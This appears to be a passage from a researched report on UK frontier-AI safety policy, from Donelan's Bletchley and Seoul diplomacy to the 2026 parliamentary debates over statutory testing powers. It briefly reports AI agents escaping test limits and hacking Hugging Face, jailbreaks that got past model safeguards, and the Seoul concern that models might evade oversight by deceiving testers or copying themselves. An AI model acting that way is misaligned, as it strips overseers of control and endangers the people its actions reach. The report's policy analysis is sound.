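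Access later became more regular. In a parliamentary answer, *Artificial Intelligence*, the minister Kanishka Narayan (2025) said the institute had tested over 30 models by October 2025, some before release and some after. That number is hard to judge without knowing how many important models the institute missed. Google DeepMind had let the institute test Gemini 3 before release, and in January 2026 an MP asked whether OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Meta had done the same with their latest models. Narayan (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence*, declined to say, citing commercial and security sensitivities. The public therefore cannot tell which companies are cooperating, and the publicity that Clark's committee wanted to use as pressure is missing.

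In June 2026, the House of Lords discussed a case in which the institute did get access. According to Westminster Brief's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), it was one of only a handful of organisations to test Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models before release. A peer said the institute had found ways around their safeguards, including some that might yield instructions for making dangerous substances, and that Anthropic had released Fable anyway. The peer wanted the institute to have the power to delay or prevent such a launch. The minister did not dispute this account. She said the government had used what it learned to advise companies and regulators, and that existing regulators were best placed to handle the risks in their own sectors.

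Peers also noted that the US government had since made Anthropic withdraw both models, by one account with less than 90 minutes' notice. Britain's institute had examined the models before the public could use them, much as Donelan had hoped in 2023. But the British government had no comparable power to act on what the institute found.

A different problem appeared in July 2026, when several OpenAI agents escaped the limits of a test and hacked Hugging Face. In the Science, Innovation and Technology Committee's *AI safety and ARIA governance* (2026), the committee's current chair, Chi Onwurah, asked ministers whether voluntary commitments were still sufficient. An agreement to test models before release offers little protection against accidents during a company's own tests. The same month, the Ada Lovelace Institute, a research group, called for a regulator that could compel access to models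 and set conditions for their release, according to MLex's *UK AI model testing leaves regulatory enforcement gap, says top research group* (2026).

### The 2026 committee report and the government's position

The Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, chaired by the Labour MP Liam Byrne, examined the whole arrangement that autumn. It heard from former employees of OpenAI and Anthropic who had left over safety concerns (*House of Commons Committee opens major new inquiry into AI security risks*, 2026). It then questioned representatives of OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta, Google DeepMind and the institute.

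The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee published its conclusions in *Guardrails for growth* on 18 November 2026. The MPs called the institute's work invaluable but identified ten gaps in Britain's arrangements, including the lack of statutory powers to obtain access to models, of agreed risk thresholds, and of any power to restrict or halt a model's deployment. They wrote that voluntary cooperation did not guarantee that the institute would see a model before release, that companies would disclose incidents, or that any action would follow when the government and a company disagreed about whether a model was safe. Just over three years after Rodda had asked about uncooperative companies, the law still did not address them.

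The MPs also acknowledged that American and Chinese companies develop most of the leading models outside Britain's jurisdiction, which supports Donelan's emphasis on international agreement. Parliament could set conditions for offering a model in Britain, but would struggle to control one that a foreign company had released for anyone to download. The committee therefore recommended an international convention as well as domestic legislation.

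Labour called for binding rules while in opposition, but as of early December 2026 its government has not announced a bill on frontier AI. In June, a peer complained that ministers were legislating on cybersecurity but hesitating over AI safety (Parallel Parliament, 2026). In September, more than 70 MPs and peers asked Prime Minister Andy Burnham to support a ban on superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than humans. The government replied that a ban was not the right approach, according to Stan's *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no* (2026). The same month, Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights found the existing law "patchy and confused" in *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026).

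Narayan (2026), by then minister for AI, told Byrne in a letter of 23 September that ministers were still considering the "full range of potential interventions". In October, Breese (2026) reported in *UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety* that the government was struggling to agree on how far rules should go and which risks they should address.

On 30 November, Burnham called for an international agreement on human control of AI, openness about risks, independent checks on developers, and the use of AI for good. According to the Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026), he asked companies to be transparent and offered the institute's help in evaluating their models. He also promised to pass a cybersecurity bill. The bill would make providers of essential services report serious attacks within 24 hours, but it would not give the institute a right to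 test frontier models.

This is still close to Donelan's approach of seeking international agreement and relying on companies to cooperate in the meantime. She waited mainly so that governments could understand the risks better. *Today's AI debate with Andy Burnham* (Byrne, 2026) reports that, after three years of testing, the institute wrote to Burnham that AI could advance faster than people's ability to control it, but that this remained "highly uncertain". If ministers wait for that uncertainty to disappear, they may never legislate, because each new generation of models brings new abilities to understand.

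## What did she do after Bletchley, up to the Seoul summit?

Donelan spent much of the six months after Bletchley linking Britain's AI Safety Institute to similar bodies abroad. She signed an agreement with the United States in April 2024. In May she announced a San Francisco office for the institute, and two days later she co-chaired the ministers' session of the second summit, in Seoul.

### The Brookings talk

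On 13 November 2023 Donelan spoke at the Brookings Institution, a research organisation in Washington. Speaking in London during the Bletchley summit, Vice President Kamala Harris had announced an American AI safety institute, and Donelan wanted the British institute to work "in lockstep" with it. She made no other new commitment. Her answers to the audience, recorded in the Brookings Institution's *AI Safety Beyond the UK Summit* (2023), show how she expected countries to cooperate without common rules.

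Donelan said Britain had never argued for a global regulator. She wanted governments to research the risks together, discuss suitable safeguards and stay close to the companies building the most advanced models. Roger Cochetti, who wrote about technology policy for The Hill, asked what companies would gain from rules that stopped at a border, since they accept regulation partly because it binds their competitors too. Donelan replied that countries would take slightly different approaches but needed some common themes, and that there was no time to wait for every country to legislate. She did not explain in her reply how a careful company could avoid losing business to a careless one abroad.

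Another member of the audience asked whether Britain might copy parts of the White House's new executive order on AI, such as its reporting requirements. Donelan did not name any, and said the United States could do some things better than Britain because most of the companies were on American soil. That was realistic, but it left Britain relying partly on rules that another government could withdraw, as President Trump did when he revoked the order in January 2025.

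She also told the audience that regulation did not necessarily stifle innovation and that businesses wanted clear rules before making long-term investments. This is compatible with her later warning to MPs about hasty laws, since bad rules can hurt businesses that want clear ones, but it gave her critics a reason to ask for a well-drafted law.

### The agreement with the United States

Donelan and Gina Raimondo, the US commerce secretary, signed a memorandum of understanding on 1 April 2024. According to the UK government's *Collaboration on the safety of AI* (2024), the two institutes intended to:

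- develop a shared approach to testing models;
- carry out at least one joint test of a publicly accessible model;
- work together on technical safety research;
- explore exchanges of staff;
- share information, within the limits of national law and contracts.

A shared approach matters because two teams can test the same model and reach different conclusions. If one institute gives a model a single attempt at breaking into a practice network, and another gives it a hundred attempts and better tools, the first may call the model harmless and the second dangerous. If both use the same method, each can rely on the other's results.

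The joint test was the only item on the list that an outsider could easily check, and it required only a publicly available model. The agreement therefore did not promise joint testing before release, the part of the Bletchley outcome that Donelan valued most. Its reference to contracts also meant that if a developer showed the British institute an unreleased model on condition of secrecy, the institute might be unable to tell the Americans what it had found.

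Donelan was more optimistic in her written statement of 16 April, the UK Parliament's *UK-US Partnership on AI safety research* (2024). She told MPs that the institutes were already aligning their methods and so would be well placed to evaluate the next generation of models. Both governments promised to seek similar partnerships elsewhere, according to the UK government's *UK & United States announce partnership on science of AI safety* (2024).

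### The San Francisco office

On 20 May, the day before the Seoul summit, Donelan announced that the institute would open its first overseas office in San Francisco that summer. A research director would lead a small technical team there, according to Government Technology's *UK AI Safety Institute to expand to San Francisco*. The government hoped to recruit local experts, work more closely with the American institute and be near the leading companies. The plan required Britain to provide staff and premises but placed no new obligations on the companies.

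The institute had grown quickly by then. In the AI Security Institute's *Fourth progress report*, Ian Hogarth recalled that when he arrived in June 2023, DSIT employed one AI researcher, who advised Donelan on policy. Less than a year later, the institute had more than 30 technical researchers and had made its testing software, Inspect, free for anyone to use. On the day of the San Francisco announcement, Donelan and François-Philippe Champagne, the Canadian minister who had led a roundtable at Bletchley, announced that their countries' institutes would work as partners, sharing expertise and lending each other staff.

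That week the institute also published its first test results, on publicly available models. Its researchers found that even basic "jailbreaks", prompts written to get around a model's safeguards, worked on these models. The finding was useful to the ministers about to meet in Seoul because the companies were relying on such safeguards to keep dangerous knowledge from users.

### The division of work at Seoul

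On 21 May Sunak and South Korea's president, Yoon Suk Yeol, co-chaired an online session for national leaders. On 22 May Donelan and Lee Jong-ho, Korea's science minister, co-chaired an in-person session for ministers, which people from companies, universities and civil society also attended.

The two days produced four main texts. Only the Seoul Ministerial Statement came from Donelan's session.

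| Text | Date | Who agreed to it | Main content |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier AI Safety Commitments | 21 May | 16 companies | Companies set their own risk thresholds and publish safety frameworks |
| Seoul Declaration | 21 May | Leaders of 10 countries and the EU | General principles on safety, innovation and inclusivity |
| Seoul Statement of Intent | 21 May | The same leaders | An international network of AI safety institutes |
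| Seoul Ministerial Statement | 22 May | Ministers of 27 countries and the EU | A plan for shared thresholds for severe risk |

The ten countries behind the leaders' texts were the same ten that had joined Sunak's meeting on safety testing at Bletchley. Their network would extend much of the British-American agreement to more countries. Members would share information about models and their risks, and monitor harmful incidents, according to the UK government's *Global leaders agree to launch first international network of AI Safety Institutes*. Opinio Juris' *The UK's Contribution to Developing the International Governance of AI Safety* (2025) counted seven more institutes created in the two years after Britain's.

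The companies' commitments closely resembled the capability scaling that Donelan had been urging on developers since September 2023. The 16 companies, including some from China and the Middle East, promised to decide when they would consider a model's risks unmanageable, taking advice from governments and safety institutes. Leading developers that had not yet published a safety framework agreed to do so before the next summit, in France, whereas Donelan's roundtable at Bletchley had set no date for such progress.

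The companies had accepted it voluntarily, however, and governments did not guarantee that they would meet it. In their Declaration, the leaders at the AI Seoul Summit (2024) only "note" the companies' commitments, and the ministers' statement does not mention them.

### The Seoul Ministerial Statement

The AI Seoul Summit's *Seoul Ministerial Statement for Advancing AI Safety, Innovation and Inclusivity* (2024) set out the ministers' plan to identify thresholds at which a frontier model's risks "would be severe absent appropriate mitigations". Mitigations are protective measures, such as blocking dangerous requests or restricting who can use a model. The thresholds would therefore describe the danger a model posed without them.

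The ministers gave two examples of abilities that could pose severe risks:

1. A model could give meaningful help to terrorists or other non-state groups trying to develop, produce, obtain or use chemical or biological weapons.
2. A model could evade human oversight, for instance by getting around its safeguards, deceiving people, or copying and adapting itself without permission.

Governments would have to make several more decisions to turn the first example into a threshold. In a hypothetical test, two groups of students with some laboratory training try to plan the production of a dangerous substance. One group can use only a web search, while the other can also use the model. Governments would have to agree how much better the second group must do before the model's help counts as "meaningful", and how skilled the students should be at the start. Setting a threshold for the second example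 is harder, because a model capable of deceiving people might behave well during the test. The ministers asked for more data on models that act with little supervision.

At Seoul, the ministers used stronger wording on loss of control than the Bletchley Declaration's "unintended issues of control". They recognised that a model might have a "capability or propensity to evade human oversight". A propensity is a tendency, so they were describing a system that might itself act against human control, as the Declaration's drafters had originally done.

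China had signed the softer Bletchley text but did not sign this one. Its representatives attended in person and took part in the safety discussions, according to the UK government's *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks*, but the government did not explain why they had not signed. The change of wording may not have been the reason, since Brazil and Ireland had also signed at Bletchley and were missing from the Seoul list. Mexico and New Zealand were new signatories. At Brookings, Donelan had called China's agreement to the Bletchley Declaration vitally important for any serious effort on the risks. By that standard, the absence of China, one of the two leading AI powers, was a setback, although the countries that signed at Seoul had agreed on more specific aims.

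The statement was also weaker than some descriptions of it. Computer Weekly titled its article *AI Seoul Summit 27 nations and EU to set red lines*. A red line usually means a limit nobody may cross, but the ministers had not proposed to ban anything. They had an "ambition" to develop proposals for consideration before the French summit, and did not say what a government should do if a model crossed a threshold.

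Donelan explained the two kinds of threshold in the government's press release. Companies would set levels of risk "beyond which they won't release their models", while countries would work out where risks become severe. A company that keeps its promise has to hold back a model that crosses its threshold, but a government that agrees a model poses a severe risk doesn't have to act.

### Systemic safety

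Donelan wanted Seoul to begin a second phase of work on AI safety. In an interview on 21 May (Landi, 2024, *AI safety summits could help shape UK legislation, Technology Secretary says*), she said the first phase had made AI a higher priority in many countries and set up a way to evaluate models. The second would look at what she called systemic safety, or how to embed safety "throughout our society".

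The idea was that testing a model cannot reveal every harm it might cause, because harm also depends on where and how people use it. A model that makes realistic pictures may pass every test for dangerous abilities, and someone could still use it to deceive voters. Society can limit the damage in other ways, such as by having social media platforms slow the spread of fake images.

On 22 May she announced up to £8.5 million in grants for research on the subject. The AI Safety Institute would run the programme with the Alan Turing Institute and UK Research and Innovation, the main public funder of British research. Shahar Avin, a researcher at Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, would lead it on secondment. Applicants had to be based in the UK, and the best projects could receive more money later, according to the UK government's *Tech Secretary unveils £8.5 million research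 funding*.

The programme also let the institute study some subjects, such as misinformation, that civil society groups had accused the Bletchley organisers of neglecting. But £8.5 million was small compared with the £100 million that the government had first given the taskforce, and the grants paid for research rather than the protections themselves.

Donelan justified the change of emphasis by saying that systems for evaluating models were "now in place". This was too generous, because the institute had published its first results only that week and still lacked pre-release access to some developers' models.

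### After the election

Donelan had little time to begin her second phase, because Sunak called a general election on the day of her session in Seoul. On 4 July she lost to the Liberal Democrats in Melksham and Devizes, a new constituency that covered part of her old one. Labour's Peter Kyle replaced her as Secretary of State.

The governments had not agreed on shared thresholds by the Paris summit in February 2025, whose declaration Britain and the United States declined to sign. A year later a British minister told the House of Lords that the institute was testing models against "clear red lines", including self-replication and deception, according to Westminster Brief. Those red lines are close to the second Seoul example, but the tests are by one country's institute. In July 2026 the foreign secretary, Yvette Cooper, was still urging governments to agree on international guardrails before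 the technology outpaced them, according to The Next Web's *UK's Cooper warns of an AI 'Hiroshima' and calls for global rules*.

The AI Safety Institute became the AI Security Institute on 14 February 2025, days after the Paris summit. The Labour government said the institute would concentrate on serious risks such as cyberattacks and chemical and biological weapons, and would not focus on bias or freedom of speech.

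The summits continued, though "safety" disappeared from their name after Bletchley. France held the AI Action Summit, and India held the AI Impact Summit in New Delhi from 16 to 20 February 2026. *King's academics share priorities for global AI summit in India* (Keating, 2026) describes the New Delhi summit as the first in a developing economy. Switzerland is due to host the next one in Geneva in 2027. Donelan had told Landi that the summits were a long-term way of keeping AI safety, innovation and inclusivity on national agendas, but delegates now divide their time between safety and many other subjects.

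Donelan appears to have said little in public about AI since leaving office, although she has taken paid work connected with it. In September 2025 she became an adviser to MAKERS, a company that trains people in AI and software skills, according to the *Advice Letter* (2025) from ACOBA, the committee that vetted former ministers' jobs. In May 2026 she became a part-time consultant to King's College London, advising its AI institute on strategy and policy.

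Two researchers at King's had received grants from the systemic safety programme she announced in Seoul. The Independent Adviser on Ministerial Standards' *Advice Letter* (2026) acknowledged that the job might look like a reward for her decisions as a minister, but judged the risk limited because officials had awarded those grants after she left. The rules barred her from lobbying the government for either employer for two years after leaving office, but not from speaking publicly about AI.
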